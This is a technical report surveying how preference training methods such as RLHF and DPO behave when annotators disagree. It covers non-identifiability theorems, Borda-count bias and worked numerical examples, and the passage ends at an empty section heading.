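# Approximate alignment objectives when annotators have different preferences

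## Preference data, the target policy and annotators who disagree

Most language models that answer questions or follow instructions have been through preference training. Human annotators mark which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer, and the developer trains the model to produce more responses like the preferred ones. The two best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO), which is simpler. Both assume that all annotators share one scale of quality and that their disagreements are noise.

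Annotators often disagree because their preferences differ, rather than because of noise. Some people want long summaries and others short ones, and a response that most users mildly like may deeply offend a few. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that a developer who fits one score per response to conflicting judgements is settling a dispute between people, whether or not anyone intended it. A developer who wants the model that serves users best on average can either try to recover that model exactly, which takes more information about the annotators than an ordinary dataset holds, or settle for an objective that comes close. Defining "close" first requires an exact definition of the target model.

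### From comparisons to a policy

Write $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for a possible response. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives each response a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$; the language model under training is a policy. A reward function $r(x,y)$ puts a number on how good the response is. Nobody observes the reward. The developer observes only that an annotator saw $y_1$ and $y_2$ and picked one of them. The usual bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and assumes that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

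$$\Pr(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Two equally good responses split a person's choices evenly, a reward difference of 1 gives the better response 73% of them, and a difference of 4 gives it 98%. So under this model a person's inconsistency measures how strongly the person feels. (Some papers put utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and multiply their difference by a "choice sharpness" $\eta$ before applying $\sigma$. The reward used here is then $\eta$ times that utility.)

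Given a reward function, the developer looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the model before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different. The weight $\beta>0$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A learned reward is accurate only near the responses it was learned from, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

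The problem has an exact solution,

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. To check this, substitute $\pi_r$ back in. The objective becomes $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when its two arguments coincide. In words, the best policy takes the reference policy and multiplies each probability by an exponential in the reward. If the reference policy makes two responses equally likely and one has a reward 2 higher, the trained policy favours it by about 7 to 1 at $\beta=1$ and by about 55 to 1 at $\beta=0.5$. With a weak penalty, then, a small error in the reward can move a great deal of probability, a danger that Halpern and colleagues also stress.

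RLHF gets to this policy in two steps: it fits a reward model to the comparisons and then runs reinforcement learning against that model. DPO needs one step, because Rafailov and colleagues read the solution backwards. Taking logarithms expresses the reward through its own optimal policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

For any policy $\pi$, write $\hat r_\pi(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. This is the policy's induced reward, the reward for which $\pi$ would be optimal. The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response and far too expensive to compute. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels as soon as one takes a difference, and the Bradley-Terry model only ever uses differences. That leaves a probability for each comparison with no separate reward function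 in it, and DPO picks the policy that makes the observed comparisons most likely by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\pi(x,y_w) - \hat r_\pi(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

with $y_w$ for the response the annotator chose and $y_l$ for the one the annotator rejected. If a single reward function really did generate all the comparisons, this works: under mild conditions the output converges to the optimal policy as the data grow.

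Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the comparison probabilities nor the optimal policy, so preference data cannot determine the constant. This ambiguity is harmless when there is one reward function, but it matters a lot when there are several.

### Averaging before or after the logistic function

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, model disagreement by sorting people into user types. Everyone of type $u$ shares a reward function $r(x,y;u)$ and follows the Bradley-Terry model with it; different types may have quite different reward functions. Let $\Delta_u = r(x,y_1;u) - r(x,y_2;u)$ be the reward difference for type $u$, and let $\mathbb{E}_u$ stand for the average over types, weighted by their share of the population. The win rate of $y_1$ over $y_2$, the share of the whole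 population that prefers it, is then

$$\Pr(y_1\succ y_2\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_u\big[\sigma(\Delta_u)\big].$$

Anonymous comparisons show which response won but not which other answers came from the same annotator, so a developer can estimate only win rates from them.

The developer, meanwhile, wants one policy for everybody. The deployed model may have no way to tell which type a user belongs to, and on some matters (truth and safety are the examples that Shirali and colleagues give) it may be better not to tailor the answer to the user. The natural thing to maximise is the average reward $\bar r(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_u[r(x,y;u)]$, minus the same KL penalty as before. The policy that does so is the target policy:

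$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\bar r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

If we repeat the DPO derivation with $\pi^*$, the difference in its induced reward is $\mathbb{E}_u[\Delta_u]$. DPO would therefore recover $\pi^*$ if people's choices followed $\sigma(\mathbb{E}_u[\Delta_u])$, which applies the logistic function to the average difference. But their choices follow $\mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)]$, which applies the logistic function to each person's difference before averaging. DPO can fail to recover $\pi^*$ because these two expressions can differ.

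*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70% of users rate a response 1 above the alternative and the other 30% rate it $M$ below. If $M=4$, the average difference is $0.7-1.2=-0.5$, so the target policy should shift probability away from the response. That difference corresponds to a win rate of $\sigma(-0.5)$, or about 0.38. The actual win rate is $0.7\times0.731+0.3\times0.018$, or about 0.52, so a single reward fitted to the comparisons ranks the response slightly above the alternative. Raising $M$ to 40 reduces the average difference to $-11.3$ but the win rate by only about half a percentage point. The logistic function is nearly flat at its ends, so comparisons barely distinguish a strong dislike from an extreme one.

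The gap disappears if all types have the same reward difference, and it is tiny when all the differences are small. This is because $\sigma(t)$ is close to the straight line $\frac12+\frac t4$ near zero, and with a straight line it makes no difference whether we average before or after applying the function. If we divide every reward in the example by ten, the two quantities are 0.4879 and 0.4875. So the gap matters mainly when people have strong and differing preferences, which is presumably also when a developer most wants to get the average right.

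Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, attribute the difficulty to the same curvature. They contrast comparisons with an older voting model in which each person votes for an option with probability equal to the utility they would get from it. In that model, the vote count is an unbiased estimate of total utility even when votes are anonymous.

A single reward function cannot always match the preferences of annotators who disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that a mixture of Bradley-Terry models need not be a Bradley-Terry model. Suppose half the population has a reward difference of 4 between $y_1$ and $y_2$ and none between $y_2$ and $y_3$, while the other half has no difference on the first pair and 4 on the second. Then $y_1$ beats $y_2$ 74% of the time, and $y_2$ beats $y_3$ equally often. A single reward function that matched both rates would imply that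 $y_1$ beats $y_3$ 89% of the time, but the true figure is 98%. Any single reward is therefore a compromise. The compromise that training produces roughly follows a voting rule called Borda count, and it depends partly on which responses the annotators happened to compare.

Data *exactly identify* the target policy if an unlimited amount of them would determine it uniquely. A method is *consistent* if its output converges to the target policy as the data grow. If the data do not identify the target policy, no method is consistent on them. Even if they do, a method can still fail by discarding the information that identifies it. Several groups have proved that anonymous comparisons do not identify the target policy, so replacing DPO with a better method cannot solve the problem by itself.

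### Why the average reward

So far, the objective has been the average reward across annotator types. A developer might instead prefer to maximise the reward of the worst-off type (max-min) or the product of the types' rewards (Nash welfare). Shirali and colleagues argue that comparison data cannot support either rule, even if every comparison is labelled with the annotator's type.

Their argument starts from the harmless ambiguity above, which now applies to each type separately. Comparisons determine type $u$'s rewards only up to a constant $c(u)$, and these constants can differ between types. For example, type A might give $y_1$ and $y_2$ rewards of 1 and 3, while type B gives them 5 and 2. The lower of the two rewards is 1 under $y_1$ and 2 under $y_2$, so max-min picks $y_2$. The products are 5 and 6, so Nash welfare also picks $y_2$. Adding 10 to both of type A's rewards changes no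 comparison probability, but the lower rewards become 5 and 2, the products become 55 and 26, and both rules switch to $y_1$. The average reward is 0.5 higher under $y_1$ both before and after the change.

The general version is short. Let $f$ be any rule that turns the list of the types' rewards for a response into one number. The optimal policy depends on differences in that number, so the policy is well defined only if, for all reward lists $\mathbf a$ and $\mathbf b$ and every list of constants $\mathbf c$,

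$$f(\mathbf a+\mathbf c) - f(\mathbf b+\mathbf c) = f(\mathbf a) - f(\mathbf b).$$

Set $\mathbf b=\mathbf 0$ and write $g(\mathbf a)=f(\mathbf a)-f(\mathbf 0)$. The condition becomes $g(\mathbf a+\mathbf c)=g(\mathbf a)+g(\mathbf c)$, and the only continuous or monotone functions with this property are linear. So $f$ has to be affine: a weighted sum of the types' rewards plus a constant. (The published statement requires only that the *ranking* of responses stay fixed, and that is slightly too weak a condition. The exponential of the average reward is not affine, yet it ranks responses the same way whatever the constants. It would give different policies for different constants, though, so the conclusion stands where it is needed.)

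The result does not specify the weights. Shirali and colleagues weight each type by its share of the population because they argue that any other weights would count people unequally and would need a strong justification.

Welfare economics has a similar, older theorem. As Maskin reports in *A Theorem on Utilitarianism*, d'Aspremont and Gevers showed that, given several reasonable conditions, a society that can compare people's gains and losses but not their absolute levels of welfare must follow utilitarianism. Maskin thought this restriction on what can be compared was somewhat arbitrary, and derived a similar result for the case where levels are comparable too. The restriction looks less arbitrary in preference learning, because comparisons reveal differences but not levels. However, comparing gains across annotators requires assuming that the same $\sigma$ holds for everyone. If one group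 of annotators answers more carelessly than another, its fitted rewards are smaller and its preferences count for less in the average.

None of this settles what a model *ought* to maximise. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of aggregation "inherently a social and policy question", and they allow that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight, or that in some settings people may have no reward function to average. An affine rule can give a group extra weight, but max-min requires someone to first fix a common zero, such as a baseline response that counts as 0 for every type. The theorem doesn't forbid such a convention, but the convention would help decide which response wins, and no number of comparisons could show that it was wrong. The result is best read as showing what extra assumptions other rules need. Aouad and colleagues support averaging with Harsanyi's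 1955 theorem, which derives a weighted sum of utilities from the premises that individuals and society all maximise expected utility and that society is indifferent whenever every individual is.

### Three ways to give up exactness

Since anonymous comparisons do not identify $\pi^*$, the developer must either learn more about the annotators or aim for a weaker target. Gölz and colleagues note that many repeated comparisons from one person would reveal that person's utilities up to a constant, which is enough to compare policies by average utility. But ordinary datasets do not record which answers came from the same person, and some annotators may supply only one.

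The most conservative way to relax the objective is to keep $\pi^*$ as the goal and approximate the likelihood. DPO already does this implicitly. It replaces $\mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)]$ with $\sigma(\mathbb{E}_u[\Delta_u])$, which is the leading term of a Taylor expansion around the average difference. Shirali and colleagues add the next nonzero term, which involves the variance of $\Delta_u$ across types. How close this brings the policy to $\pi^*$ depends on how well a few terms approximate the logistic function over the actual spread of preferences. The variance also has to be estimated, and they do this using pairs of comparisons by the same person.

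Aouad and colleagues aim to recover only the ranking of responses, using a score that places $y_1$ above $y_2$ exactly when $\bar r$ does. When rewards are linear in some set of features of the response, the learner recovers $\bar r$ up to a positive factor $k$ and an additive constant. Multiplying the reward by $k$ has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing $\beta$ by $k$, so the developer gets the right family of policies but doesn't know which value of $\beta$ gives which policy. For rewards in general, a ranking does not determine the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards, and two policies that agree on the ranking can differ a good deal. Even the ranking cannot be recovered for some populations, so the method assumes that people's departures from the average are symmetric. The 70/30 population above violates this assumption.

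Gölz and colleagues measure how well the learned policy serves people, without trying to recover the reward or its ranking. They take the highest average utility that any policy could achieve within a given KL distance of the reference policy and divide it by the average utility of the learned policy. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all populations, so a distortion of 3 would mean that users on average always get at least a third of what was achievable. A ratio, unlike a difference, depends on where zero lies, so this approach also needs a common zero, which they fix by assuming that all utilities lie between 0 and 1. The guarantee then requires no symmetry, but it allows the policy to rank two responses in the wrong order as long as users don't lose too much on average.

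## Why anonymous comparisons cannot single out the target policy

Consider two responses, A and B, and two populations of users. In the divided population, 70% of users prefer B by 1 and the other 30% prefer A by 3. In the uniform population, everyone prefers B by 0.104. (The example is a calculation made here from the Bradley-Terry model, not survey data.) B's win rate in the divided population is

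$$0.7\,\sigma(1)+0.3\,\sigma(-3)\approx 0.7\times0.731+0.3\times0.047\approx0.526,$$

and in the uniform population it is $\sigma(0.104)$, which is also 0.526. The averages, however, have opposite signs. If the reference policy makes A and B equally likely, the target policies are as follows.

| | Divided population | Uniform population |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate of B | 0.526 | 0.526 |
| Average reward of B minus that of A | −0.2 | 0.104 |
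| Target probability of B at β = 1 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Target probability of B at β = 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.74 |

In both populations, an anonymous comparison favours B with probability 0.526. With a million comparisons, we could estimate that probability very precisely but learn nothing else. Any training method therefore gets the same data in both cases and returns the same policy, which must be wrong for at least one population.

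When answers from different people are pooled, inconsistency no longer reliably indicates weak preferences, because a win rate near one half can come from people who hardly care or from people who care a great deal and disagree.

The error has no upper limit. Suppose the 30% in the divided population prefer A by 30 instead of 3. To keep the win rate at 0.526, the majority's preference for B only has to rise from 1 to about 1.11, but the average difference drops from −0.2 to −8.2. A small group with an extreme preference for B can raise the average in the same way. So unless a win rate is exactly 0 or 1, it is compatible with any average difference.

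A developer who knew that nobody's preference exceeded some limit could conclude more, though the limit would have to come from a source other than the comparisons. With a limit of 3 in either direction, a win rate of 0.526 implies an average difference between about −0.21 and 0.52, and any win rate above about 0.56 guarantees that B is better on average. With a limit of 10, the win rate needed for that guarantee rises to about 0.74.

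### Earlier versions of the result

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved the first version for language-model training in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They study "hidden context", meaning anything that influences an annotator's choice but that the learner does not see, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion the annotator was applying. In their model, people always choose the response they like better, however small the difference.

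The proof uses two populations, each split in half. In one, half the users prefer B by 3 and the other half prefer A by 1, so B is better by 1 on average. In the other, half prefer B by 1 and half prefer A by 3, so A is better by 1 on average. B wins exactly half the comparisons in both, so any ranking an algorithm outputs is wrong for at least one of them.

This proof relies on the assumption that people always pick their favourite, so their choices don't show how strongly they feel. Under the Bradley-Terry model, stronger preferences produce more consistent choices. B's win rate would then be 0.61 in one of the same two populations and 0.39 in the other, which makes them easy to tell apart.

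Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, showed that the problem remains when annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. They compare a population in which everyone prefers B to A by 0.69 units of reward with one in which half strongly prefer B and half mildly prefer A. If the strong preference is 6.91 and the mild one 0.69, B wins two thirds of the comparisons in both populations, but its average advantage is 0.69 in the first and 3.11 in the second. Making the strong preference stronger increases this gap without bound, and the mild preference barely has to change to keep B's win rate the same. Any algorithm's estimate of the average reward can therefore be arbitrarily far off, even after allowing for the additive constant that comparisons never determine.

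B is better on average in both populations, so the example shows an error in the size of the reward difference but not in the ranking. Two equally large groups with Bradley-Terry choices cannot reverse the ranking, because B wins more than half the comparisons exactly when $\sigma(\Delta_1)+\sigma(\Delta_2)>1$, which is equivalent to $\Delta_1+\Delta_2>0$. A reversal requires groups of unequal size, as in the 70/30 example, or more than two groups.

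### The general theorem

Shirali and colleagues proved the most general version in their Proposition 5.1. It shows that the ranking of responses by average reward is not learnable from anonymous comparisons whenever there are at least two responses and two user types, under any continuous choice model, including Bradley-Terry. The target policy is therefore not learnable either, because one could recover the ranking from its induced reward.

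The ranking of $k$ responses is learnable if some algorithm beats a random guess, which is right with probability $1/k!$, by a fixed margin $\varepsilon>0$ for every population. This accuracy requirement is very weak, since being right 51% of the time would be enough for two responses. The requirement on sample size is stricter. The number of comparisons $m$ may depend on $\varepsilon$ and on the average reward $\bar r$, but not on how widely individual users' rewards are spread around that average.

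Shirali and colleagues give three proofs. The simplest dilutes a population with people who don't care.

1. Suppose a suitable algorithm exists. Take any population whose average reward $\bar r$ ranks the $k$ responses without ties. From $m$ comparisons, the algorithm outputs this ranking with probability at least $1/k!+\varepsilon$.
2. Choose a large number $\gamma$ and multiply every user's rewards by it. Then add indifferent users, who give every response a reward of 0, until the original users make up only $1/\gamma$ of the population. The average reward is exactly what it was before, so $m$ comparisons must still be enough.
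3. Let $\gamma$ grow. Indifferent users choose by coin flip, and the chance that even one of the $m$ comparisons comes from anybody else is at most $m/\gamma$, which shrinks to zero. So the algorithm must output the ranking with probability at least $1/k!+\varepsilon$ even when all its data are coin flips.
4. The original population could have had any of the $k!$ rankings. On the same coin flips, the algorithm would have to output every one of them with probability at least $1/k!+\varepsilon$. These probabilities add up to more than 1, which is impossible.

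For instance, if 1% of users prefer B by 100 and the rest are indifferent, B is better by 1 on average and wins 50.5% of comparisons. If the 1% prefer A by 100 instead, A is better by 1 on average and B wins 49.5%. If only 0.01% of users have a preference, but its size is 10,000, B's average advantage is still 1 or −1, while its win rate is 50.005% or 49.995%.

Another proof connects the result to Arrow's impossibility theorem. Running the algorithm separately on each pair among three responses creates a voting rule in which the outcome for each pair depends only on the votes on that pair. A robust version of Arrow's theorem implies that any such rule that almost always produces a consistent order from random votes must be close to a dictatorship. Ranking by average reward is far from a dictatorship, so the algorithm's probability of error cannot be arbitrarily small.

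The theorem doesn't conflict with the exception for linear choice models, which Halpern and colleagues also mention. Probabilities must be between 0 and 1, so a linear model only makes sense when reward differences stay within a fixed range. Step 2 of the dilution proof multiplies rewards until their differences fall outside any such range, so the proof doesn't apply to linear models.

### Populations that comparisons do identify

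The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that every algorithm fails for some populations, but an algorithm can still work for others. For example, DPO works as intended when everyone has the same reward function.

Some disagreement is harmless too. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary preference learning ranks responses by their average reward if users' departures from each response's average rating are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each response (with a mild condition to rule out odd cases). They consider these assumptions fairly typical because many familiar kinds of noise satisfy them. But the assumptions require people to disagree about every response to the same degree, which seems unlikely when one response is bland and the other takes a side on a contested issue. The divided population violates the assumptions and the uniform population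 trivially satisfies them, yet both produce the same win rate, so a developer cannot tell from the win rate whether the assumptions hold.

Comparisons among more responses can also help. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, studied populations with exactly two Bradley-Terry types. They proved that with at least five responses, the win rates for all pairs determine each type's share and rewards (up to the usual constants), except for a set of populations of measure zero. A population drawn from a smooth distribution has zero probability of being in that set. Outside that set, the win rates therefore also determine the average reward and the target policy.

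Counting equations and unknowns makes five responses a plausible threshold. With $n$ responses, each type has $n-1$ free reward differences, and the split between types adds one more unknown, for a total of $2n-1$. Each of the $n(n-1)/2$ win rates gives one equation. Four responses therefore give 6 equations for 7 unknowns, while five give 10 equations for 9. This count doesn't prove that five responses are enough, because equations like these can have several solutions. Zhang and colleagues used computer algebra to check one case with five responses, then algebraic geometry to extend the conclusion to almost all others.

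Relying on this result in practice would be a mistake, because it assumes two types, choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and perfect knowledge of every win rate. Zhang and colleagues leave open how many comparisons an estimate would need, and Halpern and colleagues point out that real feedback covers only a sparse set of pairs.

The definition of learnability resolves an apparent conflict with Proposition 5.1, which also applies to two types and five responses. As $\gamma$ grows, each diluted population may remain identifiable in principle, but identifying it takes more and more comparisons. If 1% of users care, a win rate is within half a percentage point of 50%, and it takes about 10,000 comparisons of a pair just to reduce the standard error to that size. So for two types and many responses, the theorem mostly rules out a sample size that is sufficient however people's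 preferences are spread. Procaccia and colleagues likewise note that their theorem, whose proof uses two responses, is consistent with the findings of Zhang and colleagues.

With more types of annotators, the information can be missing altogether, no matter how many responses people compare. A simplified form of the remaining proof by Shirali and colleagues shows this with three responses and three equally large groups. Each group has a different favourite, which it chooses over either other response two thirds of the time, and is indifferent between the other two. For any pair, one group chooses the first response two thirds of the time, another one third of the time, and the third half the time, so every win rate in the whole population is exactly one half.

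We can apply the construction of Procaccia and colleagues inside the groups. In two of them, everyone prefers the favourite by 0.69. In the third, half the members prefer it by 6.91 and the other half dislike it by 0.69, which produces the same two-thirds win rate. That group's favourite is the best response for the population, ahead of the others by about 0.8 on average. But the data would be pure coin flips whichever group was split, so no sample size can reveal which response is best. The same construction works for any number of responses.

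### What a disagreement means

A developer might only want to know why annotators split, which is a more modest question than which response is better on average. The annotators may have lasting differences of opinion, each may be unsure, or they may have had no preference and picked only because the interface made them. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) ask when comparisons can distinguish these explanations. Their model assumes neither Bradley-Terry nor a reward function.

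In the model, an annotator who sees a pair of responses may favour one, favour the other, or have neither preference (a tie, say, or a wish to abstain). Each annotator has a stable type, which fixes the probabilities of these reactions. Three numbers then describe the pair:

- $\mu$, the net preference: the probability of favouring one response minus the probability of favouring the other, averaged over annotators.
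- $\tau$, the persistent disagreement: the variance of that net preference between types.
- $\alpha$, the share of reactions with no preference either way.

If the interface forces a choice, annotators without a preference flip a fair coin. The win rate is then $(1+\mu)/2$, so anonymous comparisons determine $\mu$. The main theorem is that they determine nothing more about the pair. The same data are compatible with every combination of $\alpha$ and $\tau$ that satisfies

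$$0\le\alpha\le 1-|\mu|,\qquad 0\le\tau\le 1-\alpha-\mu^2,$$

and with no others. At a win rate of one half, all annotators might be wavering between the two responses ($\tau=0$, $\alpha=0$), or half might always choose one and half the other ($\tau=1$, $\alpha=0$), or nobody might have a preference at all ($\tau=0$, $\alpha=1$). These cases call for different responses: averaging out the noise, tailoring answers to the user, or asking annotators something else. For any two cases that produce the same comparisons, every test based on those comparisons gets at least one of them wrong half the time or more.

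It is generous to assume that annotators without a preference choose by flipping a fair coin. Saravanan and colleagues point out that if these annotators leaned towards one side, for example by picking whichever response came first, even $\mu$ would be confounded with $\alpha$. The theorem also treats each pair separately, so it does not use the links between pairs that Zhang and colleagues exploit.

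Two changes to data collection supply the missing information. Letting annotators abstain reveals $\alpha$, and asking the same annotator the same question twice reveals $\tau$, because the rate at which different annotators disagree exceeds the rate at which annotators contradict themselves by exactly $\tau/2$. In the 70/30 example, two randomly chosen annotators disagree about 50% of the time in both populations. Annotators contradict themselves about 30% of the time in the divided population and 50% of the time in the uniform one, so repeated questions would distinguish them. This method assumes that an annotator's two answers are independent given the annotator's type. Annotators who remember their first answer and stick to it would make disagreement look more persistent than it is. Saravanan and colleagues tested their estimators only on synthetic data built from their own proofs, which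 confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how real annotators behave.

Even if we know that a disagreement is persistent, we still can't tell which response is better on average. Suppose 30.5% of users prefer B by 6.91 and 69.5% prefer A by 0.76. As in the divided population, B's win rate is 0.526 and annotators contradict themselves 30% of the time. But B is now better by about 1.6 on average, whereas in the divided population it was worse by 0.2.

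### Relaxing the goal or learning about annotators

Because of the theorem, the developer must either accept a weaker target or get more information about the annotators. Zhang and colleagues assume in advance that there are only two types of annotator. This assumption takes the place of collected information, and the developer has to hope that it is true.

Even a weaker target can require extra information about the annotators. Shirali and colleagues' correction to DPO includes a variance term, which they prove standard estimators cannot obtain from anonymous comparisons. A method that aims only for high average utility does not need the variance, but its worst-case guarantee is limited when each annotator answers only once. The extra information can range from a record of which two answers came from the same person to a label from every type of user on every comparison.

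## What the standard objective learns instead

DPO and ordinary reward modelling still converge when annotators disagree, but they treat the win rate $\mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)]$ as if it were $\sigma(\mathbb{E}_u[\Delta_u])$. This makes them the crudest approximation to the target policy. More data removes the sampling noise but not the bias from this approximation. We can describe that bias by how the responses end up ranked or by how much weight each user gets.

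### Ranking by average win rate

In an election, Borda's rule gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. Preference learning follows a version of this rule with win rates in place of points. Let $D$ be the distribution from which the developer samples responses for comparison. The Borda count of a response is its average win rate against an alternative drawn from $D$:

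$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D}\big[\Pr(y\succ y')\big].$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, reward modelling ranks responses by their Borda count, and Shirali and colleagues adapted the result to DPO. The proof only needs the condition for a minimum of the loss. Take a pair of responses with win rate $p$, and let $d=\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')$ be the difference between their induced rewards. The pair contributes $-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$ to the loss, and the derivative of this with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d)-p$, the fitted win rate minus the true one. Raising $\hat r(y)$ raises $d$ in every comparison that involves $y$. So at the minimum, the errors for $y$ have to cancel on average:

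$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D}\big[\sigma\big(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')\big)\big] = B(y).$$

Let $G(t)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D}[\sigma(t-\hat r(y'))]$. This function is strictly increasing and is the same for every response, and the condition becomes $G(\hat r(y))=B(y)$. A response therefore has a higher induced reward exactly when it has a higher Borda count, so training raises the probability of the Borda winner by the largest factor.

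The proof assumes that both responses in a pair come independently from $D$ and that the model can give every response its own reward. A real network shares parameters between responses, so its rewards will follow the Borda order only approximately. Identity preference optimization (IPO), a method related to DPO, uses the Borda count directly as its objective.

If one reward function generated all the choices, the fit would match every pairwise win rate and the Borda order would be the true order. Otherwise, the fit is only guaranteed to match each response's *average* win rate, which depends on the responses it was compared with.

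### The order depends on the sampled alternatives

Shirali and colleagues give an example with three responses and two equally common user types. The table adds the Borda counts for two ways of sampling, calculated from the rewards.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |
| Borda count, $y_3$ is 2% of samples | 0.5005 | 0.5014 | 0.453 |
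| Borda count, equal sampling | 0.524 | 0.507 | 0.468 |

On average $y_2$ is best, and it narrowly wins its direct comparison with $y_1$ (50.2%). But $y_1$ beats $y_3$ 57% of the time, while $y_2$ beats it only 52% of the time, so $y_1$ looks better the more often responses are compared with $y_3$. With $y_1$ and $y_2$ sampled equally often, raising the share of $y_3$ from 2% to 4% is enough to rank $y_1$ first. Poor coverage isn't the cause, since all three responses appear in the data throughout and there is no limit on how much data we collect.

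The third response can reverse the Borda ranking of the other two without being anyone's favourite. If $y_3$ is worth 2 to both types, it has the lowest average reward of the three. Without $y_3$, $y_2$ has a higher Borda count than $y_1$, but when $y_3$ is added and all three are sampled equally, $y_1$ leads by 0.62 to 0.55. The target policy ranks $y_2$ above $y_1$ in both cases.

The order also depends on how consistently people choose. If we halve all the rewards in the table, everyone's favourite and the ranking by average reward stay the same, but under equal sampling the Borda order of $y_1$ and $y_2$ flips to the correct one.

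For a language model, $D$ is usually determined by which model generated the candidate responses and how it was prompted. Changing either changes what DPO converges to, though developers probably don't think of this as changing the objective. Near-duplicates have the same effect, since a dataset with many slight variants of one response samples that response more often. Procaccia and colleagues proposed requiring preference learning to be robust to such clones, which current methods are not.

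Sampling stops mattering when a single reward function reproduces every win rate exactly, because the errors in the minimum condition are then all zero and average to zero under any $D$. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), which studies annotators who attend to some comparisons more closely than others, gives a test for this. A single Bradley-Terry reward fits if and only if the log odds of the win rates, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for win rate $p$, sum to zero around every cycle of responses. In the earlier example with win rates of 74%, 74% and 98%, the sum around the cycle is $1.05+1.05-4=-1.9$, so no single reward fits.

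This test needs only anonymous data, but passing it is weak evidence that the fitted reward is the right one. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* points out that data can pass even when annotators systematically favor familiar formats or concise answers, and the fitted reward then includes that bias. Data from annotators with different preferences can also pass.

### Medium-length summaries

Suppose a third of users want long summaries, a third want short ones, and the remaining third slightly prefer medium ones. Shirali and colleagues use the following rewards. The policies in the last two rows are calculated for this report, using a reference policy that makes the three lengths equally likely.

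| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Borda count, equal sampling | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.499 |
| Target probability at β = 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| DPO probability at β = 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

When medium meets short, types A and C each pick medium 73% of the time, because both prefer it by 1. Type B prefers short by 3 and picks medium only 5% of the time. The average is

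$$\tfrac13\,(0.731+0.047+0.731)\approx 0.503.$$

Medium beats long by the same margin, and short and long tie. Medium therefore wins, although no type strongly prefers it and it has the lowest average reward. Type B's preference is three times as strong as A's or C's, but B's choices are only about 1.9 times as far from an even split, and the types with mild preferences outnumber B two to one.

These win rates pass the cycle test. A single reward that puts medium 0.013 above the other two reproduces all of them, so medium ranks first under any sampling distribution. A developer who checked the fit would find it perfect, even though the learned reward difference has the wrong sign.

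The margin is very small, however, and DPO fails here mainly by treating the lengths as almost equal. At β = 0.1, its policy stays very close to the reference policy, while the target policy produces almost no medium summaries. The example is also close to a threshold, since the Borda count would correctly rank medium last if every reward were 5% smaller. If every reward were twice as large, medium would win 59% of its comparisons and the error would be substantial.

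### How much each user counts

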